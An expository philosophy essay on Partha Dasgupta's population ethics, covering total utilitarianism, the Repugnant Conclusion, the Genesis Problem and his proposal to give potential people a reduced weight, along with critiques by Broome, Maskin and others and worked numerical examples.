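# Partha Dasgupta's population ethics: total utilitarianism, the Repugnant Conclusion and the weight of potential people

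## The total view, the Repugnant Conclusion and what Dasgupta objects to

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live. Partha Dasgupta, an economist at the University of Cambridge, has worked on it for more than half a century. His other research covers poverty and the natural environment, and includes the British government's review *The Economics of Biodiversity*. He holds that existing people are morally permitted to give less weight to people who might never exist than to themselves.

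Dasgupta's first paper on the subject, "On the Concept of Optimum Population", appeared in 1969. He developed his ethical objections to the standard theory in "Lives and Welfare" (1983), a working paper that became "Lives and well-being" (1988). He returned to them in *An Inquiry into Well-Being and Destitution* (1993), "Savings and Fertility: Ethical Issues" (1994), Part V of *Human Well-Being and the Natural Environment* (2001) and "Regarding Optimum Population" (2005). "Birth and Death", a long working paper of 2016, grew into the central essay of *Time and the Generations* (2019), which also includes comments on the essay by several other economists.

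Well-being means how good a person's whole life is for that person, on a scale that lets us compare lives and add them up. A life at zero well-being is neither good nor bad, and a life above zero is good. A future person will exist whatever we do, whereas a potential person will exist only if we make a particular choice. In a same-number choice, the same number of people will live on either option, as when a couple expecting a baby pick a hospital. Deciding whether to have another child is a different-number choice.

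### Sidgwick's sum and Parfit's objection

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, in both kinds of choice, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of happiness over everyone who ever lives. He saw that this meant population should grow past the point where average happiness is highest, until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is highest. With well-being in place of happiness, this is total utilitarianism, or the total view. On this view, twenty people at a well-being of 5 (a sum of 100) make a better outcome than ten people at 8 (a sum of 80).

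In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit applied that arithmetic to very large populations. If ten billion people have excellent lives, each with a well-being of 100, their total is one trillion. A population of slightly more than a trillion people, each with a well-being of 1, has a larger total, so the total view ranks it as better, although each of those lives is barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The economist Tyler Cowen points out in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (2001) that the comparison deliberately ignores whether such a population could exist, because it is meant to show how we value quantity of life against quality.

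Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes another argument that leads to it. The argument starts with a population whose lives are excellent and adds people whose lives are good but less so, which seems to make nothing worse. It then gives everyone the same well-being, slightly above the new average, which looks like an improvement. The resulting population is larger than the first and has a lower level of well-being, yet it appears to be better. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to a population whose lives are barely worth living.

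### The Genesis Problem

Dasgupta approached the question as an economist and assumed that resources are limited. He imagines someone outside the world who decides, before anyone exists, how many people there will be. He calls this the Genesis Problem and distinguishes it from the Actual Problem, in which existing people consider adding others.

Let N be the number of people, all alike, and K the stock of natural resources. Together they produce an output A·F(K,N), where A stands for the state of knowledge and institutions. Each person consumes an equal share, c, and U(c) is the well-being of someone who consumes c. In the form given by the economist Eric Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the chooser picks N to maximise

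N·U(c), where c = A·F(K,N)/N.

Adding one person changes this sum in two ways. It rises by U(c), the newcomer's own well-being. It also falls, because everybody's share shrinks. The newcomer consumes c and adds only A·F_N to output (F_N is the extra production from one more person, per unit of A), so the others give up c − A·F_N between them. Multiplying by U′(c), the well-being that a little more consumption brings, turns this into lost well-being. At the best N the gain equals the loss:

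U(c) = U′(c)·(c − A·F_N).

Dasgupta calls this the Sidgwick–Meade rule, after Sidgwick and the economist James Meade. In the standard model an extra worker always produces less than the average worker, so the right-hand side is positive, and U(c) must be positive too. Everyone the chooser creates therefore has a good life, though this doesn't settle how good.

To illustrate with an example that is not Dasgupta's own, suppose output stays at 100 however many people there are, so that A·F_N is zero, and let U(c) = 1 − c^(1−η). Well-being is then zero at a consumption of 1 and approaches 1 as consumption grows without limit. When consumption rises by one per cent, the benefit of extra consumption, U′, falls by about η per cent. The rule becomes U(c) = c·U′(c), which gives c = η^(1/(η−1)).

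| η | Best consumption per person | Number of people | Well-being, as a share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | about 1.50 | about 67 | 0.80 |
| 11 | about 1.27 | about 79 | 0.91 |

With η = 2, total well-being is 25 for fifty people, 18.75 for twenty-five and 16 for eighty. As η rises, the best consumption falls towards 1, where well-being is zero. Dasgupta uses a well-being function of the same shape. In a paper with S. J. Beard in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), he shows that for such functions the best consumption on the total view is at most about 2.7 times the consumption at which well-being is zero.

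The last column complicates the usual account of this result. Maskin describes the people at such an optimum as leading good lives, "but barely". That is right about their consumption but not their well-being, because with η = 11 they already have ten elevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption could give them. In this family of examples, well-being moves closer to zero if newcomers are productive. If each extra person produced half of what they consumed, the best consumption for η = 2 would drop from 2 to 1.5 and well-being from a half to a third. So the Genesis Problem leads to large populations at low consumption, but whether it leads to anything like Parfit's crowded world depends on details that his thought experiment leaves out.

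The best population on the total view depends heavily on the shape of U. In *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality* (2012), the economist A. B. Atkinson shows that with other concave functions (functions on which an extra unit of consumption never adds more well-being than the previous unit did), the best population can be as small as one likes. For example, suppose well-being is c − 1 up to a consumption of 50 and stays flat after that. With an output of 100, the best population on the total view is then two people.

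Few would guess that concern for equality favours a larger population in this model. If the chooser adds up the square roots of people's well-being, a standard way of giving priority to the worse off, the best population when η = 2 rises from 50 to about 67. Everyone in the model is equally well off, so there is no inequality to reduce, and the square root only makes many small amounts of well-being count for more relative to a few large ones. Atkinson quotes Dasgupta as saying in 2005 that he had known the result for a long time and still found it puzzling.

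Maskin doubts economists' usual reasons for assuming that U is concave, which are a dislike of inequality and a dislike of risk. He argues that a dislike of inequality should be reflected in the rule for combining people's well-being, which in the Genesis Problem is simple addition. A person who avoids gambles does have a concave utility function in the sense economists use for choice under uncertainty, but that function need not measure how well the person's life goes, and the Genesis Problem involves no uncertainty. Maskin allows that U may be concave for other reasons. His doubt matters because Dasgupta and Beard take their value for the curvature of U from studies of how people consume under risk.

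Maskin's other doubt is about production. A larger population allows more specialisation, so up to a point extra people may raise output per head. This would change what follows from average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average well-being. Dasgupta dismisses that view as absurd because in the standard model every extra person lowers the average, which makes the best number zero. With gains from specialisation, the average is highest at a definite population above zero, though a smaller one than the total view favours. Suppose that ten people could produce 40, twenty could produce 60 and forty could produce 80. An average utilitarian would choose the ten, who have 4 each. With η = 2 the total view favours the forty, who have 2 each.

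### Whether the conclusion is repugnant

Dasgupta wants smaller populations than the total view implies, but in 2016 and 2019 he does not object to that view on the grounds of the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Birth and Death* he writes that Sidgwick misinterpreted the zero of the scale, that this may be why philosophers find it repugnant that the theory seems to favour births, and that the problems with the theory "lie elsewhere". He adds, in a line that Maskin quotes, that once we have placed the zero properly, we should accept that life is "good at any standard of living exceeding it".

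Dasgupta may not always have thought so. Cowen reports that in the 1988 paper Dasgupta pictured Parfit's crowded world as full of the "wretched of the earth" and rejected the conclusion for that reason, without asking whether a life just above zero might be better than wretched. By 1994 he was asking that question. The philosopher Tim Mulgan (2002), in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, counts the 1994 paper among the attempts to defend the total view by setting the zero high, and Christopher Cowie (2016), in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, finds much the same test for a good life in 1994 and 2005 as in the later manuscript. Dasgupta's view therefore seems to have changed between 1988 and 1994, but the change may have been smaller than it looks. Someone who thinks that the wretched of the earth fall below zero can reject a world full of them and still not object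 to a world of lives just above zero.

Dasgupta's argument about the zero, as Cowie reports it from the manuscript, runs roughly like this:

1. Whether the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant depends on what a life just above zero is like.
2. People tend to picture the life of someone who only just prefers to go on living.
3. That preference is a poor guide. Religious prohibition, fear of dying, loyalty to family and a deep resistance to suicide, which natural selection has built into us, can keep a person alive in misery. Such a life may be well below zero.
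4. A better test is to pause before creating a person and imagine the life in store for them.
5. By that test the zero lies above the World Bank's poverty lines of one or two dollars a day, and possibly far above them.
6. A life just above zero is therefore a good life, and a very large number of good lives is nothing to recoil from.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, but step 5 is shakier. Cowie asks us to imagine a child who will live on less than three dollars a day, with little schooling and few political rights, and to think only of the child's own well-being. One reasonable person could say that creating this child would be fine, since billions of people have had lives of that kind or worse, and another could say that it wouldn't be. The test is therefore compatible with a zero level high enough to remove the repugnance and with one low enough to leave it in place. Cowie concludes that we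 don't know what lives just above zero are like, so the Repugnant Conclusion counts neither for nor against the total view.

The level at which the zero is set matters a good deal in practice. Atkinson puts it at $1.25 a day, takes well-being to be the logarithm of consumption and arrives at a best consumption of $3.40 a day, less than a seventh of the world average. With a zero of $5, the best consumption would be about $13.60. Dasgupta does not always set the zero as high as step 5 suggests. He and Beard suppose a zero of 1,500 international dollars a year, or about four dollars a day. With their value for the curvature of U, everyone would then live on about eight dollars a day under the total view. Readers who find that prospect dismal will think the zero is still too low.

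As for step 6, even if every life above zero is good for the person who lives it, it does not follow that enough such lives make up for the loss of ten billion excellent ones. Parfit (2016) describes the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be better, and a person can hold that belief wherever the zero lies. Cowie replies by imagining a smaller population whose people live as far above our ten billion as those ten billion live above the crowded world. Preferring the ten billion to this smaller population trades quality for quantity just as steeply, yet he feels no repugnance at it. If others share his reaction, much of the repugnance at the crowded world must come from the low quality of its lives, as Dasgupta supposes.

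Mulgan's reply on Parfit's side seems harder to answer. The total view also ranks bad outcomes. Suppose ten billion people are in agony, at −100 each. A population of slightly more than ten trillion people at −0.1 has a lower sum, so the total view ranks it as worse. If the zero is low, people just below it have miserable lives, and one might accept this ranking. But if Dasgupta is right that the zero is high, those trillions have lives that many of us would call tolerable, perhaps even decent, and the total view still ranks their world below the one with ten billion people in agony. Raising the zero therefore makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept but makes this conclusion harder to accept. Dasgupta's own theory, in which existing people count the well-being of potential people at a reduced weight, doesn't obviously help, since the weight shrinks both sums in the same proportion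 when everyone in both populations is a potential person.

### Critical levels

Another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to keep the zero of well-being where it is and change what counts as an improvement. Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's well-being before adding. With a critical level of 10, ten billion people at 100 contribute 90 each and a trillion people at 1 contribute −9 each, so the smaller population has a far higher total.

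Under a critical-level theory, adding a good life can make an outcome worse. If the critical level is 10, ten extra people at a well-being of 5 contribute −50 in all, and one extra person at −30 contributes −40. It would therefore be better to add one person with a bad life than ten people with good ones. In the abstract of a 2016 lecture, *Birth and Death*, listed on Oxford Talks, Dasgupta says that the theory has "intractable problems". One of them follows from his view that every life above zero is good, since a positive critical level treats some of those lives as losses. Someone who has already raised the zero also has less need of a critical level.

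Maskin mostly agrees with Dasgupta but sees one narrow use for a critical level. If the chooser in the Genesis Problem is a parent and the population is the parent's children, the parent will want those children's lives to be really good and might well decline to create a child whose life would be merely good. In the example with η = 2, a critical level at a quarter of the highest possible well-being would raise the best consumption from 2 to about 2.7 and lower the number of children from 50 to 37 or 38. This sensibly describes what a parent may care about, but it gives little support to the claim critical-level utilitarians need, which is that the world is worse for containing the extra children.

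### The fault that Dasgupta finds

Dasgupta objects to how the total view counts potential people. Economists usually require a ranking of outcomes to be symmetric, meaning that if two people swap levels of well-being, the outcome is neither better nor worse. Among people who exist anyway, this is impartiality. In *The Ethical Foundations of Population Policies*, Dasgupta observes that the standard theory of optimum population extends the requirement to potential people, so that creating someone at a given level of well-being counts for as much as raising an existing person from zero to that level.

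He thinks this extension still lacks the defence it needs. In the 1988 paper he argues that non-existence is not a state anyone can be in. An existing person who misses out on a benefit is worse off than they might have been, but if a couple decide against another child, there is no child who is worse off as a result. He concludes that different-number choices differ in kind from same-number choices, and that we shouldn't expect a single ethical ranking of outcomes when the size of future generations is open to choice. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997) he traces the failings of both average and total utilitarianism to a defective concept of personhood.

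None of this shows up in the Genesis Problem, because nobody exists yet and everyone is equally potential, so giving everyone's well-being equal weight requires no sacrifice from existing people. Real decisions about births are Actual Problems, which people who already exist have to settle. Dasgupta would let those people multiply the well-being of potential people by a weight t of less than 1.

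## Giving potential people less weight than existing people

Parents and couples who might become parents face most Actual Problems, and unlike the chooser in the Genesis Problem, they can't choose from outside the world. In his paper with Beard in Roussos and Bowman's collection, Dasgupta separates two questions for population ethics: which populations would be desirable, and which choices about having children people can justify to themselves. He argues that answering the first doesn't answer the second. Maskin finds this convincing and agrees that, once there are several generations, we should consider the choice from the standpoint of the people now alive.

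This argument is incomplete. Parents dividing a meal among three children don't have an impartial standpoint outside the world either, yet Dasgupta still wants them to count each child equally. If existing people may depart from impartiality only when they decide about births, something about potential people has to explain why.

### What potential people lack

Part of the explanation is Dasgupta's claim that non-existence is not a state. If a couple decide against having a daughter whose well-being would be 6, there is no daughter who has a well-being of 0 instead.

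The philosopher Jan Narveson used a similar thought in 1967 to reach a stronger conclusion, as John Broome recounts in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996). The argument starts from the premise that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Existing can't be better for the daughter than not existing, because not existing would then be worse for her, and if she never existed, there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Narveson added that if we owe our duties to particular people, a couple who stay childless have failed nobody. On this view, the daughter's happiness gives the couple no reason to have her. Broome thinks most of us share the underlying intuition that adding people with good lives is neutral in itself.

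Dasgupta doesn't go that far. In the 1994 paper, which Broome quotes, he writes that adding a person is a good thing because "good lives are part of the good", even though it doesn't serve the interests of the person added. But he thinks potential people have no claim on us. Members of a community, by which he mainly means a family, have special claims on one another. A child who already belongs to the family can demand a share of what the family has, but a potential child can't. Dasgupta puts the word "they" in quotation marks when he says that potential persons are not members of our community.

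So we have two reasons to look after an existing child, because the child has a claim and the child's good life is part of the good. Only the second is a reason to create another child. That would explain why a potential child's well-being counts, but for less than an existing child's. Broome doubts that the two ideas fit together. Even if they do, we can't work out from them how much less a potential child's well-being counts.

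### The sleeping daughter

In 2016 and 2019, Dasgupta introduces his theory with an example named after Sleeping Beauty. According to the abstract of his *Birth and Death*, the example brings a "relatively mild notion of person-hood" into any theory that ranks outcomes by well-being alone. Harcourt (2020), in *Unravelling the 'P' Word in Environment and Development*, outlines the book's version, in which a couple's daughter lies unconscious and Dasgupta considers both whether to revive her and whether to have a daughter at all.

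Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviving the daughter would lower each parent's well-being by 2 and raise her lifetime well-being by 6. For another couple, having a daughter would also lower each parent's well-being by 2, and her lifetime well-being would be 6. Total well-being rises by 2 in either case, so the total view favours the revival and the birth equally. Yet many people would think it terrible to leave the first daughter asleep but wouldn't blame the other couple for staying childless. The amounts of well-being can't account for that difference, but the fact that the sleeping daughter is already a person could.

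I think most readers will accept the contrast, but so will someone who agrees with Narveson and gives potential people no weight at all. It supports a weight below 1 but doesn't show whether the right one is nine tenths or zero. Reviving the daughter is also a rescue, and her parents took on duties towards her when they had her, so personhood may not fully explain the contrast.

### A limited right to favour ourselves

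Dasgupta bases the permission to give potential people less weight on the "agent-centred prerogative", which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982. It lets each of us give our own interests a certain number of times more weight than other people's. With a factor of three, you could refuse to give up 10 units of well-being if others would gain 25, but not if they would gain 50.

Dasgupta adopts a much weaker version, in which existing people favour themselves only over potential people, and only while deciding whether to create them. They don't favour themselves over one another or over children they already have. In a passage that Tyler DesRoches quotes in a review of the 2019 book, Dasgupta adds that potential parents know in advance that they will want to share equally with any children they have.

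Scheffler's prerogative is also reciprocal, since the person you give less weight may give you less weight in turn. Potential people cannot do this, as Dasgupta and Beard acknowledge. But if non-existence is not a state, this is not unfair, because a couple who decide against a child exclude nobody, and a child they do have gets an equal share.

### The weight t

Broome puts the theory into a formula. If J is the group of existing people, they rank each outcome by

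(total well-being of the members of J) + t × (total well-being of everyone else),

where t is a number from 0 to 1. In his later work Dasgupta writes μ for t. At t = 1 the formula gives the total view, and at t = 0 the existing people consider only themselves. In Broome's two cases below, everyone outside J is a potential person.

The formula reduces the weight of bad lives as well as good ones. With t = 1/4, a child whose life would be at −8 counts as −2, so the formula favors having the child if the couple would gain 3 between them. That is hard to accept, and Dasgupta's reasons don't support it, because the child would be a real person with a legitimate complaint against the parents. Applying t only to lives above zero would avoid this result and seems consistent with his argument.

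### Choosing in two stages

Existing people choose an outcome in two stages. First, they group together the options that contain exactly the same people and keep the option in each group with the largest unweighted total. Then, from the options they kept, they choose the one with the highest sum under their own weights.

Stage one protects the child. Without it, parents could plan to have a child and keep most of the family's resources for themselves, on the ground that the child counted for less when they made the plan. In 1988 Dasgupta asked whether it would be ethical for parents to bind themselves to such a plan even if they could. Broome notes that Dasgupta didn't answer explicitly, but his procedure rules such plans out.

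In the simpler of the two cases, each member of a couple has a well-being of 1 whatever they do. They can have no child, a child at 2 or a child at 1. The two options with a child contain the same three people and have totals of 4 and 3, so stage one rules out having the child at 1. In stage two the couple compare 2, for staying childless, with 2 + 2t, for having the child at 2. If t = 0, these are equal and the couple may do either, as Broome thinks most of us would say.

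If t is above zero, as Dasgupta believes, they should have the child. Scheffler's prerogative doesn't permit them to stay childless, because having her improves the outcome at any positive weight without lowering their own well-being. The size of t matters once having her would make them worse off. At t = 1/4 the child adds 0.5 to their weighted sum, so they may stay childless if having her would lower their combined well-being by more than 0.5. On the total view the loss would have to exceed 2.

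In the other case, two parents with one child are considering a second:

| Option | Parents and first child | Second child | Ordinary total | Weighted sum at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 4, 6 | 1 | 15 | 14.1 |
| b | 4, 4, 5 | does not exist | 13 | 13.0 |
| c | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 | 12.4 |

Comparing these options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. Option a seems better than b because it is better for the first child and worse for nobody. Option b seems better than c for the same reason. But c seems better than a because its total is larger and the two children fare equally well.

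The two-stage procedure gives a definite answer. Stage one compares a and c, which contain the same four people, and drops a because its total is 15 and c's is 16. Stage two compares b, whose value is 13, with c, whose value is now 12 + 4t. The family should choose b if t is below 1/4 and c if t is above it.

If c were not available, a would pass stage one, and the family should choose a over b. Adding c therefore makes a family with a low t switch from a to b, although they never choose c. Economists usually count such a switch as a failure of rationality. Broome thinks it is what we need here, because our intuitions about these choices shift in the same way. He is more troubled that the procedure rules out a, even though a has the highest weighted sum for the existing family whenever t is below 2/3.

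### The effect on population size

Dasgupta and Beard apply the theory to a population of N0 identical adults who can add N1 children. The adults produce all the output and the children only consume. Everyone will share equally, so the adults choose N1 to maximise

(N0 + t·N1)·U(c), where c is output divided by N0 + N1.

Take the earlier invented example, with an output of 100 and U(c) = 1 − 1/c, and let there be 20 existing people.

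| t | Best total population | People added | Consumption per person | Well-being per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 10 | about 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 1/4 | 20 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

The last row is easy to check. The first newcomer would have a well-being of about 0.8 and would lower the well-being of each of the 20 existing people by about 0.01, or 0.2 in all. Adding that person is worthwhile only if 0.8t is more than 0.2, so t must be above 1/4.

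The answer also depends on the number of existing people, N0. In this example the best total population, as long as anyone is worth adding, is 50 − N0(1 − t)/(2t). If output were still 100 and t = 1/4, ten existing people should increase the population to 35, but twenty should add nobody. As N0 approaches zero, the best total approaches 50 for every positive t, which is the answer to the Genesis Problem.

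Maskin describes a version closer to Scheffler, though he doesn't recommend it. In this version, one existing person chooses and gives the reduced weight to everyone else, including other existing people. With the numbers above and a weight of 1/4, this person would favour a total of 48 or 49, compared with 20 under Dasgupta's rule. Discounting potential people therefore has a large effect only because existing people give full weight to one another's losses.

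The model also leaves out what parents gain from having children. In the book, Dasgupta begins with people's reasons for having children, which range from wanting to transcend themselves to wanting security in old age, as Frederik Pfeiffer and Marijan Šteko point out in a review. If children raised their parents' well-being, the best population would be larger, and even a low t would not necessarily mean that nobody has children.

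### How small t might be

To estimate t, Dasgupta and Beard look at how families behave. They say that t could in principle be inferred from the rules couples use to decide when to stop having children, but they know of no study that has tried this. They point instead to the time and money Western parents spend on their children's health and education, especially when the children have special needs. This suggests that people care far more about the children they have than about those they might have had. They settle on t = 0.05 for illustration and call it "a lunge in the dark".

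The behaviour they describe fits a low t, but also other values. Parents who stop at two may give a third child's well-being a weight of 0.05, or a weight of 0.5 while expecting that child to greatly reduce the well-being of the rest of the family. We can't infer the weight without knowing how large a loss they expect. Parents' choices may also differ from what they could justify.

The choice of weight matters a great deal. Dasgupta and Beard consider a world in which each generation exactly replaces itself. They set the zero of well-being at 1,500 international dollars a year and use a rough estimate of what the biosphere can sustain. The rows below for weights of 1 and 0.05 are theirs, and the others apply their formula to different weights.

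| t | Best consumption per person (dollars a year) | Best world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 80 billion |
| 0.5 | 3,750 | about 51 billion |
| 0.1 | 9,750 | about 7.6 billion |
| 0.05 | 17,250 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.01 | 77,250 | about 120 million |

In the 2019 book Dasgupta uses weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The economist Robert Solow, who wrote the foreword, suspected that these were too low, thinking of his devotion to his own children and grandchildren. That devotion is compatible with a low weight, because the weight doesn't apply to descendants who already exist. But Solow also doubted that the values were intuitive, and Dasgupta, who had worked backwards to them from population numbers, conceded the point.

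Pfeiffer and Šteko defend the low values, citing a 2003 paper by S. Frederick. In that paper, people's answers implied that saving one life now was worth saving anywhere from less than one to about 45 lives a century later, depending on how Frederick asked. This is evidence about how people weigh saving lives at different times, but it doesn't show how they weigh creating a person against benefiting someone who already exists.

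We can reasonably find t by working backwards if we are more confident about the right population than about the weight. If 80 billion people on 3,000 dollars a year seems clearly too many, that counts against t = 1, given the other assumptions, but it could equally count against the zero of 1,500 dollars. A total utilitarian who set the zero at 8,625 dollars would also arrive at 2.4 billion people on 17,250 dollars each. So we can't tell from the population numbers alone whether potential people should count for less or whether a good life takes more than Dasgupta and Beard assumed.

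## Whether goodness can depend on which generation is choosing

The two-stage procedure determines what a family should choose, but not which of its options is best. Under most theories that compare outcomes, that question has one answer, which holds for everyone. Dasgupta rejected this view in 1988 for choices that change how many people will exist. He argued that the outcomes of such choices have no overall ethical ordering, that is, no single ranking that compares every pair of outcomes without going in a circle.

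There are two ways to give up a single ordering. One is to allow gaps in it, as Adam Morton does in his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994). On his view, we may be unable to rank a world with an extra happy person against the same world without her. The other, which Dasgupta takes, is to use many complete rankings, one for each population.

He took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested in 1982 that moral betterness might depend on a point of view. Sen meant that an outcome could be morally better from where I stand and morally worse from where you stand. As Broome stresses, this is more than the familiar fact that an outcome can be good for me and bad for you. Nearness also depends on where one stands, so people in different cities can correctly rank the same places differently. Paris is nearer than Rome for someone in London, but Rome is nearer for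 someone in Milan.

The family of three considering a second child has three options. In option a, the parents have 4 each, the first child has 6 and the second has 1. In b, there is no second child and the first has 5. In c, all four people have 4. With t = 0.1, the existing family ranks a above b and b above c. The enlarged family counts everybody fully, including the second child, and ranks c above a and a above b.

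Neither ranking can run in a circle, because each gives every option a number. This matters to Broome because he thinks circular betterness is impossible. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall", and comparatives can't run in a circle, so anyone taller than Ann is taller than everyone shorter than her. "To the left of" can run in a circle, as it does for people sitting round a table, because it doesn't compare how much leftness each person has. The philosopher Larry Temkin had argued that betterness might be circular, since different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Broome replies in *The Value of a Person* that if our judgements form a circle, they must be about something else, perhaps about what we ought to do.

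### Choices that depend on what else is available

The family's choices do form a circle. If t is below 1/4, they should choose a when the options are a and b, b when the options are b and c, and c when the options are a and c. No single ranking could produce these choices, because its top option would win every pairing it appeared in.

Broome welcomes the family's switch from a to b when c is added, but the switch violates a standard condition of rational choice that Sen called property α. Under this condition, an option that is right to choose from a list should still be right when other options are removed, but b stops being right when c is removed.

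In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT (2024), finds such patterns implausible and compares them to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, Morgenbesser orders apple. When the waiter mentions that there is also cherry, he says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Option c is like the cherry pie, since the family doesn't choose c, but adding it makes it wrong to choose a.

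But c affects the case for a, whereas cherry pie has no bearing on whether apple is better than blueberry. If c is unavailable, the second child could never have had more than 1. If c is available, her parents could have given her 4 and chose to give her less. She has a complaint only if c is available, so it seems reasonable for the family's choice to depend on that.

Thornley adds that, on views like this, removing a wrong option can make another option permissible. The parents couldn't exploit this by signing away the money that would have raised the second child to 4, because option c would still be available when they signed. They would be choosing option a in two steps, which stage one already rules out.

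### What a potential child is owed

Broome has deeper doubts about the grounds for t. Dasgupta explains the choice of b over c by treating the second child as an outsider to the family, whose well-being counts for less. Broome thinks this misdescribes her position. An outsider who hopes to join a community has an interest in joining, which the members' own interests may outweigh. An unconceived child has no interest in being born, because being born wouldn't make her better off than she would otherwise have been. She isn't a "person-in-waiting", as he puts it in *The Value of a Person*. So even if members of a community may give outsiders less weight, that can't justify giving potential people less.

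Dasgupta can hardly dispute the point about interests, since he holds that non-existence is not a state. In 1997, the year after Broome's critique, he argued that potential people, unlike future people, cannot be parties to a contract, but he still kept his generation-relative theory.

A defender could drop the comparison with outsiders and rely on Dasgupta's other claim, that a good life is worth creating because good lives are part of the good. Broome objects to this too, arguing that if the reason for creating someone has nothing to do with her claims, her lack of a claim can't explain why existing people should give the good of creating her less weight than their own good.

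A possible reply to both objections is to write Dasgupta's weighted sum in another way:

t × (total well-being of everyone) + (1 − t) × (total well-being of existing people).

This gives the same result without discounting anyone's well-being. Each unit of well-being counts for t because it is part of the good, whoever has it. A unit that goes to an existing person counts for a further 1 − t, because existing people have claims on one another. With t = 0.1, the good of everyone favours c over b by 0.3, and the claims of the existing family favour b over c by 0.9. The second child's well-being doesn't count towards the 0.9 because, as Broome insists, she has no claims.

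This reply, however, undermines the 1988 thesis. The term for everyone's well-being ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does. If that term measures goodness, there is a single ranking by goodness, and the weighted sum tells existing people what to do once they have counted their own claims. Scheffler's prerogative fits this reading well, since it permits people to do less than the best. Broome (2005) draws a similar distinction in *Should We Value Population?*. He rejects the intuition that adding a person is neutral as a claim about goodness, but allows that it may be defensible as a claim about what we ought to do.

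### When the second child would be someone else

Broome's next case changes only who the second child is. Option a′ gives the parents and first child 4, 4 and 6, as option a does, and the second child again has 1, but she is a different person from the second child in option c. Parents could bring this about just by conceiving a month later.

Stage one compares only options that contain exactly the same people, so c no longer rules out the unequal option. In stage two, with t = 0.1, a′ scores 14.1, b scores 13 and c scores 12.4. The family should therefore choose a′, although they should have rejected a in favour of b. Broome finds this hard to accept, because a and a′ differ only in who exists, and Parfit had argued at length that such a difference shouldn't matter.

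The obvious repair is to group options in stage one by the number of people in them. Then c rules out a′ as well as a. But Broome points out that betterness would then be relative to a number of people rather than to a community whose members have special ties.

This is less of a problem if we read the weighted sum as goodness plus claims. Stage one can then keep the option with the most good for each population size, without appealing to any community. This reading also fits the 1988 paper, which contrasts different-number choices with same-number choices.

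The repair removes part of the justification for stage one. In a, the second child can complain that her parents could have given her 4, but in a′ she can't, because she wouldn't exist if they had chosen c. The case against a′ rests entirely on c's larger total, while the first child has a claim to 6 rather than 4. The idea of claims doesn't explain why the larger total overrides that claim when the number of people is fixed, yet may give way to it when the number is open, so a defender must find another explanation.

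Grouping outcomes by number of people is also fragile. Michael St Jules notes in *repugnance and replacement* that adding one person to the fairer outcome puts it in a separate group, so the unfair outcome passes stage one.

### What the existing family's ranking means

Suppose b is unavailable and the parents can settle on a or c before they conceive. The existing family ranks a above c, by 14.1 to 12.4. Yet Broome thinks the parents ought to choose c, and the two-stage procedure also selects c.

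Broome doubts Dasgupta means that c wins only because the enlarged family would later insist on sharing equally. That explanation would depend on what the enlarged family will actually do, whereas Dasgupta discusses only what they ought to do. It also couldn't explain why the parents should choose c when they can fix the result in advance. The enlarged family's ranking seems to have moral authority over the parents even before they enlarge the family. The parents also belong to both families, and it would be odd for them to work towards a until conception and towards c afterwards.

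Broome therefore asks what it means for a to be better than c relative to the existing family. It can't mean that a is more in the family's interest, because a ranking by their interests would give other people no weight. Nor can it mean that they ought to choose a.

One answer is to apply t only to people who are potential in the comparison being made. The second child exists in both a and c, so she counts fully when those two are compared, and c wins by 16 to 15. This fits the passage that DesRoches quotes, in which potential parents expect to share equally with any children they have. But she is a potential person again when either option is compared with b, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which is the circularity that Dasgupta had kept out of the rankings.

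In the abstract of his 2016 working paper, Dasgupta considers the charge that his theory is incoherent because it doesn't give a fixed relation between outcomes. He answers that this would be incoherent only if we evaluated outcomes "from nowhere", whereas in his theory the evaluation depends on which outcome we view the others from. The abstract of his lecture that year, on the Oxford Martin School's page *'Birth and Death' with Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2016), describes "shifting population domains" and calls the apparent intransitivity "illusory". In the family's case, a beats b and b beats c from the standpoint of three people, while c beats a from the standpoint of four. We get a circle only if we combine judgements made from different standpoints.

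This removes the contradiction and meets part of Broome's objection about a and c, since the two families can rank those options differently without either being wrong. But it doesn't explain why the three people who are choosing should use the enlarged family's ranking to compare a and c, and their own to compare b and c. Similarly, a Londoner looking for the nearest city has no reason to measure from Milan. The reply also doesn't answer Broome's other objections. Even if the rankings are coherent, t still needs a justification, and the rankings can still treat a and a′ differently.

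### Generations or individuals

If betterness depends on a standpoint, we also need to know why it should be a generation's. Sen's idea and Scheffler's prerogative both apply to individuals. When one existing person does the weighting, as in the variant that Maskin describes, that person chooses the number of new people, N1, to maximise

(1 + t·(N0 + N1 − 1))·U(c).

Everyone in this model is alike, so all N0 existing people agree on the answer.

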